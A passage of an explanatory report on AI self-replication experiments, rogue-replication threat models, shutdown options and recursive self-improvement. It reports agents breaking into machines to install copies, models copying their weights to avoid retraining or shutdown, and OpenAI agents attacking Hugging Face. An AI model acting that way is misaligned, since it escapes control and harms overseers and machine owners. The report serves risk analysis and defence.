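- The skill to install itself: the system has to move very large files, add missing software, and start both the model and the agent software that connects it to tools.
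- Money or stolen access: it has to rent the machine or break into it.
- Persistence: the copy has to keep running when the owner restarts the machine, notices the extra load or sends a bill.

A closed model can't avoid the first requirement by copying only its agent software, because the copy would still send every request to the company's servers and would stop working when the company closed the account. Most of the experiments have therefore used open-weight models.

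Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish whether a system can copy itself if it tries (capability) from whether it would try (propensity). With an open-weight model, capability is enough for an outbreak, because a criminal or a government can tell the model to spread. Propensity matters more for closed models, since the companies that run them are unlikely to give that instruction.

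### Early tests of capability

The first complete demonstrations came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 32 open-weight models. The researchers told each model to set up a running copy of itself in a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The model had to work out the steps, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. They counted a trial as a success if the copy ran independently and responded to a greeting.

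Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven. One system that succeeded three times had only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on a good personal computer. Systems with greater general ability tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues thought the companies had failed to bring out their models' full abilities. This may be true, but Pan's team made its own test easier by giving each system the passkey for its new container, so the system didn't have to find a machine, pay for one or break into one.

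Other researchers tested the skills one at a time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, draws on RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that the institute's researchers introduced that April. The tests include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed more than half the variants of 15 of the 20 tests when it had ten attempts at each. But a system that can do every step separately may still fail to do them in sequence. If it had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of eight independent steps, it would complete all eight only about 17 per cent of the time.

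On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute found that models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. It judged them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would also have to avoid detection.

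*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, shows how much the results depend on the test. It tested eight models on five simple tasks, such as duplicating a file, scheduling a program to restart and placing a copy in a neighbouring container. The models passed in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. GPT-5 passed two of its five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, passed all five. The benchmark left out buying computing power because it was too complicated to simulate.

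### Copying without instructions

To measure an agent's propensity to copy itself, researchers have to give it a reason to do so without telling it to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service. Each agent ran as part of the service, on a cluster of machines where it could start more copies of itself. In the first test, requests overloaded the service and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The researchers measured the "overuse rate", the share of trials in which an agent started more copies than the task required.

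Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made more copies of itself than the task needed in all ten trials, starting 66 altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the same problem every time with 20 copies and never made more than it needed. The two models were equally capable of copying themselves, so a test of capability alone would not have shown this difference.

In the second test, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Claude Sonnet 4 now made more copies than it needed in nine trials out of ten. Across both tests, more than half the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

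That description is too strong. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, and starting extra copies is an ordinary way to keep a service running. In the second test, starting copies was close to what they had been told to do. The closed models didn't copy their weights, which stayed on the companies' servers. The experiment is better evidence that agents can be wasteful with machines they control than that they would try to escape.

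Some of the more detailed conclusions rest on very few trials. When the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini still made copies in two trials out of ten. When they added that failure would lead to a shutdown, it made copies in three. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard rules for self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be due to chance.

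Researchers have found stronger signs of a propensity to self-copy by putting a system in conflict with its developer's plans. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system doing an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

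By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence that models attempt to replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with the results of the experiments, which gave the models an unusual motive, because the institute was looking for attempts without one. But its finding covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and companies now train agents to pursue goals for much longer, which gives the agents more reason to avoid interruption.

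### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues were the first to combine hacking with replication, in work published in May 2026 by the American non-profit Palisade Research. In over 1,000 trials, they told an agent to break into a second machine and install a complete working copy of a model and its agent software there. They gave the agent the target's address but not its vulnerabilities. A trial succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

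Many agents refused because the task looked like unauthorised access. The published success rates leave those trials out, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
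| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring capability, especially with open-weight models, because anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse. The rates that include refusals are a better guide to what a closed model would do for a customer who asked.

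Claude Opus 4 broke into the target in every trial but almost never managed to install a working model. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often, so nearly all of the improvement within nine months came from better copying. In 2025, the AI Security Institute had found that installation was one of the stages where models were weakest.

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could spread a different model. The copy would have only Qwen's ability to make further copies.

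The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first and gave it a single instruction. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and the new copy went on to the third and then the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The last copy worked and could have continued the chain.

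This was a much easier task than spreading across the internet. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences, suitable chips and plenty of storage. The researchers had arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name. They had also told the agent to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether it would do so without being told.

### How far the copies could spread

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many machines each copy can reach. If a copy attacks m machines and succeeds with probability p each time, its reproduction number is

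R = m × p

In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, 9 per cent of second-stage attempts and 6 per cent of third-stage attempts produced a working copy, again excluding refusals. At those rates, a copy needs about 11 to 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, and the outbreak grows only if copies make more attempts than that. The third-stage rate is based on only six successes in 94 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 13 per cent. With refusals included, the third-stage rate was six in 421, or about one in 70.

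Suppose that 10,000 reachable machines have suitable chips and a flaw the agent can exploit. If copies try each machine once and succeed 6 to 9 per cent of the time, the outbreak ends with 600 to 900 copies. Repeated attempts or a better model would raise the total, but not above 10,000, the number of machines available. Air and colleagues say that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

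With enough machines available, the copies could multiply quickly compared with the pace of police work, though more slowly than computer worms. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour and every copy kept trying, the number of copies would double every 8 to 12 hours at a success rate of 6 to 9 per cent, and about every two and a half hours at 33 per cent.

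Some security experts were not worried by Palisade's result, and the paper itself contains good reasons for calm. Real servers often have several layers of protection. Copying the larger model meant moving about 119 gigabytes onto each machine, and running it would occupy expensive chips that their owner presumably wants to use. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy chips are normal wherever people work with AI, and that the agents varied their methods from one copy to the next. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. By then, a growing outbreak would already have reached most of the machines it could infect.

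The experts' view seems right for now, but the limit is rising. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size and ran on a single data-centre chip. It is also small enough to run on the most powerful gaming computers, according to a threshold that Air and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI. If later models of that size become good at hacking, the possible hosts will include home computers.

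### Whether copies would evolve

Grey and Segerie argued that copies of an AI system would vary, so selection would favour the ones best at evading people. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tests whether this could happen. He first points out that copying a weight file produces an exact duplicate, and without inherited differences, selection cannot favour one copy over another.

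A copying program could introduce small random changes to the weights. Hintze tried this with 400 populations of tiny models that played a simple game. The starting model got half of the rounds right, and its descendants averaged no more than 60 per cent. Harmful mutations built up, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve other populations stopped evolving because a mutation had disabled the line of code that produced mutations. Models with that mutation copied themselves perfectly, which gave them an advantage.

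A model can also reproduce by writing a large amount of text and training a new model on it. Errors in the text become inherited differences. Hintze based this method on von Neumann's scheme for self-reproducing machines. The smallest models could evolve this way, but real language models need far more computation. Teaching a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about two days on a leading AI chip, and the new model kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming card, and the models people worry about are many times larger.

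This is a good answer to the strongest form of Grey and Segerie's claim, but it doesn't remove the concern. An agent also carries instructions, notes and tools, and copies could change these without touching the weights. Copies whose notes described a good hiding place would survive more often and could pass those notes on. In another route, which Hintze describes but did not test, a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy a little further on new material. He also warns that someone could breed tiny replicators to exploit a security flaw, since evolving them takes little enough computing power to be feasible today.

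An agent can also adapt without evolving. When it meets a new defence, it can try to work out a way round it, whereas a pathogen depends on a chance mutation.

### The rogue replication argument

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published the best-known account of how this might become a large-scale threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In outline, the argument is this:

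1. Capable weights get out, because a company publishes them, a thief steals them or a model escapes.
2. Agents running on those weights earn money and use it to obtain more chips.
3. They hide in many small groups of machines, so that the authorities can't find them all.
4. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm, with nobody in control of it.

METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, provided the agents were competent enough. It suggested that they could start with email fraud against businesses, where taking 5% of the existing criminal market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. A copy would therefore have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, and $100 million would rent between about 5,700 and 11,400 such chips for a year. Renting chips also avoids the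 shortage of vulnerable machines.

The second step is the weakest. Rogue agents would compete with human criminals, who can run the same models and also have bank accounts, accomplices and legal identities. Honest work would pay badly, because customers could hire the same model from a legitimate company without the risk. Large-scale fraud would also attract the attention of banks and police. The agents would probably be less capable than the newest closed models, which defenders could use. The AI Security Institute put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025.

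For METR's argument to hold, rogue agents need only cover their costs and make more copies than they lose, even if they can't outcompete everyone. Human gangs often collapse when police arrest their leaders, but a population of copies has no leader to arrest. The argument therefore plausibly describes a future danger, though nobody has shown that any existing model could manage the second and third steps for long.

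Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger safeguards under their own rules.

### Who could shut the copies down

If a closed model misbehaves on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. But the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off or repair copies it doesn't host, and users can easily remove safeguards, as the AI Security Institute points out. A website can delete the weights it distributes, but people will keep the copies they have already downloaded.

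Cloud companies have more power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres once somebody has found out which machines it is using. It is unclear whether a system running on personal computers could be shut down at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a dangerous model would very probably be small enough to run on a group of machines that no government monitors. If only a few people had received the weights, the authorities might prevent further sharing, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

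*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends that cloud companies, online banks and freelancing websites check who their customers are, to slow the spread of AI systems that copy themselves. This would make the second step in METR's argument harder. However, passing such checks is one of the skills RepliBench tests, and models did best at obtaining money and computing power. Checks that rely on an uploaded document may soon be of little use, so companies might have to meet some customers in person or trace payments to someone they can hold responsible.

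*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal register of AI agents. An agent that copied itself would have to register the copy, and banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The paper acknowledges that people could still copy an open-weight model onto hardware outside the scheme. The register would only limit what such a copy could buy. This would affect an agent that had to pay for computing power, but might not affect one that relied on stolen access.

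A register could also help establish who is responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes runaway copies whose actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed the agent, though no one has authority to shut down the whole population. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, but it does little about a copy whose origin nobody can trace.

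A few researchers have considered emergency measures against a rogue AI. A 2025 RAND report by Vermeer examines trying to shut down the internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses two of his gentler ideas, both of which would involve releasing another uncontrolled replicator. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that would seek out and delete the rogue system, but it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. The other is "digital vermin", simple programs that would spread quickly and compete with the rogue system for computing power, though Vermeer is unsure they could.

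Switching machines off might not be enough, since copies could lie dormant until people restored the network. Replacing the machines would give almost complete confidence that the copies were gone, but according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, governments would do this only if the damage had become nearly existential. An electromagnetic pulse would disable hospitals and water systems along with the AI, so no government would use it against a few thousand copies committing fraud, even though an outbreak of that size would be the easiest to stop.

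Even without such measures, defenders could stop an outbreak from growing by keeping the reproduction number below one. They would still have to remove the existing copies, because a copy can run as long as its machine does, and a single survivor could start another outbreak once defences weakened. The best place to begin is the machines with suitable chips, which are expensive and much rarer than ordinary computers. Many of them belong to companies that already employ security staff. If the owners repaired known flaws and watched for unfamiliar models, a copy might have to attack hundreds of machines to leave one successor. This would work less well once capable models ran on home computers, whose owners have no security staff.

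The most effective decision comes earlier, when a developer chooses whether to publish the weights. The developer could first remove the model's tendency to refuse, since others will do the same, and then test whether it can break into machines and install itself. Withholding weights hurts universities, small companies and poorer countries, which depend on open models. That is hard to justify for models that can copy themselves only onto undefended test machines, but it would be much easier to justify for one that could do so on ordinary company networks.

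## AI systems that build better AI

The copies in Palisade's experiment were no more capable than the model that started the chain. An AI system could become dangerous without leaving its developer's data centre if it designed a better successor, which might then design a better one still. People made this argument long before AI could do any research.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, described in 1959 how this might happen, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The best-known version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In outline, it runs as follows:

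1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

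I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also believed human survival depended on building it soon. By 1998 he had changed his mind. The writer James Barrat found an autobiographical note in which Good suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction" in that earlier claim, because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

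The fifth step of the argument does not follow from the fourth, though Gizmodo calls the argument "a simple and elegant proof". Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, or take longer to design. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

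The third step is also less secure than it looks. Thousands of people build a frontier model together, so a machine that outperformed any one of them might not outperform the whole group. But a company could run thousands of copies of the machine, which weakens this objection.

### When self-improvement speeds up

A simple model shows what the fifth step requires. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research.

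When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce shows how the time changes. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are very different for different values of r:

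| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same time | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 years | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within about three years and five months. No real system could do this, so r would have to fall as the software approached its physical limits. The software might have improved a thousandfold long before then.

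An r below one does not rule out a dangerous burst of progress. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that handing research over to AI multiplies research effort by ten. A doubling in capability that used to take a year would take just over five weeks, the next ten weeks, and the third about five months. The software would become eight times as capable in less than nine months before progress slowed to its old pace.

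### Estimates of r

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They measure efficiency by how little compute developers need to train a model of a given ability. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled every year. The companies' staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down.

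Other estimates of efficiency give quite different answers. The table applies the same method to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, on the assumption that research effort tripled every year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
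|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 3.3 times as long |
| Pretraining of frontier-scale models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.1 times as long |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | The same time |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.9 times as long |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.7 times as long |

In 2025 Forethought, the organisation that estimated how fast robot factories could copy themselves, used a similarly wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether r for AI research is above or below 1. All these estimates also describe years when people did most of the research and companies kept buying more chips, so r could be different once AI does the work on its own.

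### Compute, experiments and data

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They might instead spend much of their time waiting for chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much compute for experiments. Better researchers could make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists have tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

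Training compute might also run short. Some software improvements have helped large models much more than small ones, so their full benefit may depend on adding chips. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips could then discover excellent methods that it lacked the chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may instead be because researchers expected to have ever more chips and so looked for methods that suit ever-larger models. If so, they might find different methods once the supply of chips stopped growing.

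Some researchers think better data explains most of the gains that appear to come from better software. Companies can filter a body of text for quality only once, but they can keep making new practice tasks for their models, and AI could help. Such tasks work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It's much harder to automate practice at running a hospital or judging which research question matters.

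The parts of the work that AI cannot improve can also limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Efficiency would only double, and growth would speed up only temporarily.

Some of these limits could ease as more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop that improves only software from wider loops in which AI also designs better chips and eventually builds the factories that make them. The wider loops would probably start more slowly, because redesigning equipment and building factories takes time. Public opposition can slow them too. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American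 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share at less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. The figure doesn't measure how many of the ideas were Claude's, since an engineer may have chosen the feature, described it to Claude and rejected two earlier attempts. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines are a poor measure of progress when AI can write them so easily.

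Anthropic has since tried to measure research more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate would be too high if they overestimated Claude's contribution. The increase over six months is still too large to dismiss, unless the ratings also became much more inflated during that time.

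That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

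The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers are using much more AI than they did, but the chart doesn't measure how much they discover with it.

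Tests of research skill give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make software run better, but do poorly at complex debugging. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. People have long cited judgement about what to try next as something AI lacks, so this result deserves more attention than the amount of code AI writes.

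Original research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to generalize from, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but the study suggests that an agent can carry out every step of a project and still produce research that experts would not accept.

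### Whether progress is accelerating

AI could do a large share of AI research without speeding it up much if the remaining human work limited the pace. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, meaning two years' progress in one. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to boost research to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no increase in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points. If r is about 1, progress accelerates only if those extra points more than double the research effort, which works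 out at roughly 15 per cent more research for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be strengthening.

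This is the best calculation available, but a different estimate of r could reverse its conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the requirement falls to about 7 per cent a point, and 9 per cent would be enough. The lowest estimate raises the requirement to about 42 per cent. The effect in recent months may also be much larger than the average since early 2025. But some of the gains in engineering may never carry over to the rest of the research.

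In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, how likely it was that growth in effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast and the lower ones could both be right, because a system might be able to build its successor without doing so any faster than people do.

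### How self-improvement could end in catastrophe

Self-improving AI would threaten a civilisation only if it gave people or an AI system the means to do enormous harm before others could respond. Better AI and fast progress are not dangerous in themselves.

AI systems could pass faults to their successors. A model that writes training code, makes training data and marks the answers can influence the next model in many ways, whether or not anyone intended it. This influence can be hard to detect. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the same model on those numbers alone. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect depended on both models having the same starting point,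 so a company could reduce the risk by using an unrelated model to make the data.

An attacker could also use this route. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Checks between generations would remove many faults. If each round of testing had an even chance of finding a particular fault, the fault would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving five rounds. But this calculation holds only if the fault doesn't affect the tests. A model that had learned to deceive its testers and helped write the next tests might make each round easier to pass.

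People could also stop understanding the systems they are supposed to control. If engineers merge eight times as many lines of code, they must read eight times as much, read less carefully or leave the reading to AI. They will probably leave most of it to AI, which works well as long as the AI reviewers don't share the author's blind spots. After several generations of models, the company might have nobody who knew why a model worked or what a change would do to it. It could still switch the model off, but only if someone noticed a problem and the business could run without it. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, and says that monitoring and shaping the systems' behaviour would then matter much more.

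AI can help with safety research too, by explaining code, testing models and looking for hidden faults. But self-improvement will probably be fastest where a computer can check the results, and safety is difficult to check. A computer can easily measure whether a program runs faster, but a model that behaves well in every test may only have learned what testers look for. Capability could therefore improve faster than safety even if a company put equal effort into both.

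Faster research would also speed up weapons development. Cunningham and colleagues expect early acceleration in fields such as software, mathematics and computational chemistry. Software matters most in the short run, because an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw in a computer worm right away. A new pathogen still needs a laboratory, and a million drones need a factory, so existing controls on materials and equipment would keep some of their value. But governments would have less time to prepare. If ten years of research happened in two, they would have two years to design defences instead of the ten they now expect.

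An extreme concentration of power might not require weapons. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company because it could happen inside a few data centres, while an explosion that also needed new chips and factories would involve many countries and industries. In the model with r = 2, a lead grows over time. Suppose two companies follow the same path, on which software first doubles in quality after a year, and one starts a year before the other. The leader's software is twice as good when the second company starts and nearly twelve times as good two years later. With r = 1, it would still be only twice as good.

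In practice the second company would also make progress during that year. It could hire the leader's staff, steal its methods or learn from its products. Open-weight models have so far trailed closed ones by less than a year. A leader that wanted to keep its advantage would therefore have a reason to use its best models internally and release them late or never, and the public would know least about the most capable systems.

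### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that AI helps with AI research. Their best argument is that companies have added AI labour along with people and chips, and so far progress has been steady but has not sped up. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, so companies need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of growth. AI labour may simply replace the extra people that AI companies would otherwise have had to hire, leaving the pace of progress about the same.

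The kind of help AI gives also matters. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot's harvest looks impressive at first because it picks the low fruit, but it may not be able to reach the rest. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in today's evidence, while others see researchers using new tools, as they always have. The first electronic computers, for example, helped engineers design better computers without anyone losing control of them.

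These arguments are strong reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun. They are weaker as predictions, because AI systems become more capable with each generation. In early 2025, AI agents could manage only short programming tasks. They now carry out whole projects, though the results are not yet good. Progress could look steady for years while people limited its pace, then accelerate when AI took over the last few tasks that only people could do, and the earlier record would give little warning of the change.

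Milton Mueller makes a broader criticism in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Mueller argues that the idea rests on the assumptions that intelligence is a single, unlimited quantity, that machines would have wishes of their own, and that a clever enough machine would have power over the physical world. He would rather governments dealt with particular uses of AI and the people responsible for them.

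Good's version is open to all of these objections. His machine surpasses people at everything, and he says little about what it would need besides intelligence. But the model with r doesn't assume general intelligence. It requires only software that improves software, with no goals beyond its assigned task. Faults can pass from one AI model to the next even if no machine seeks power, and a company can use AI to dominate its rivals even if every system follows instructions. Mueller's point about the physical world is stronger, and is a good reason to doubt that an explosion in software would quickly spread to everything else.

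He is also right to worry about distraction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as central to how companies sell themselves to investors. A company that says its AI is about to improve itself may attract money and make ordinary rules on privacy or fraud seem irrelevant. Most of the evidence that Claude and OpenAI's models are taking over research comes from companies with this incentive. But these companies have also published inconvenient results, such as Anthropic's report that it did not find a twofold acceleration, and several of the people most worried about self-improvement have nothing to sell. Their fears should be judged on the evidence, but outsiders cannot see most of it.

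### What the companies could report

The companies publish selected results, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last measure would be the most useful, because it would distinguish AI that carries out researchers' ideas from AI that replaces researchers.

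Some of the missing figures would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the compute used to train each model and a breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers might guess badly, but their answers would indicate whether compute or the number of researchers limits progress more. A randomised trial would be more reliable but much more expensive, because a company would have to give some teams less help or compute than others.

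Governments could use such figures as evidence for activating rules they had prepared in advance, as Chan and colleagues propose. For example, a government might require more oversight once AI-generated ideas accounted for half of a new model's improvement. The 15 per cent requirement is too uncertain to be a legal limit. A company could also avoid the rules by understating the share of ideas that came from AI, so auditors would need access to research records to check it.

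## Company limits and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic and OpenAI set limits on AI research done by AI before any legislature did. Each company wrote its own limits, tests its own models against them and can change them. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had announced the attack.

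### How a threshold works

A company threshold combines a named capability, a test and a promise. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Its policy required stronger security and filters for a model with that ability, so the company added them before releasing it.

With thresholds, nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. A company can develop weaker models freely and add safeguards only when a test gives it a reason to. But the test may miss an ability that better prompting would have revealed, and the company may find its promise to add safeguards inconvenient when it has to keep it. Eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic made what it calls a minor revision to its policy, so that the stronger security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders (Anthropic,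 2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

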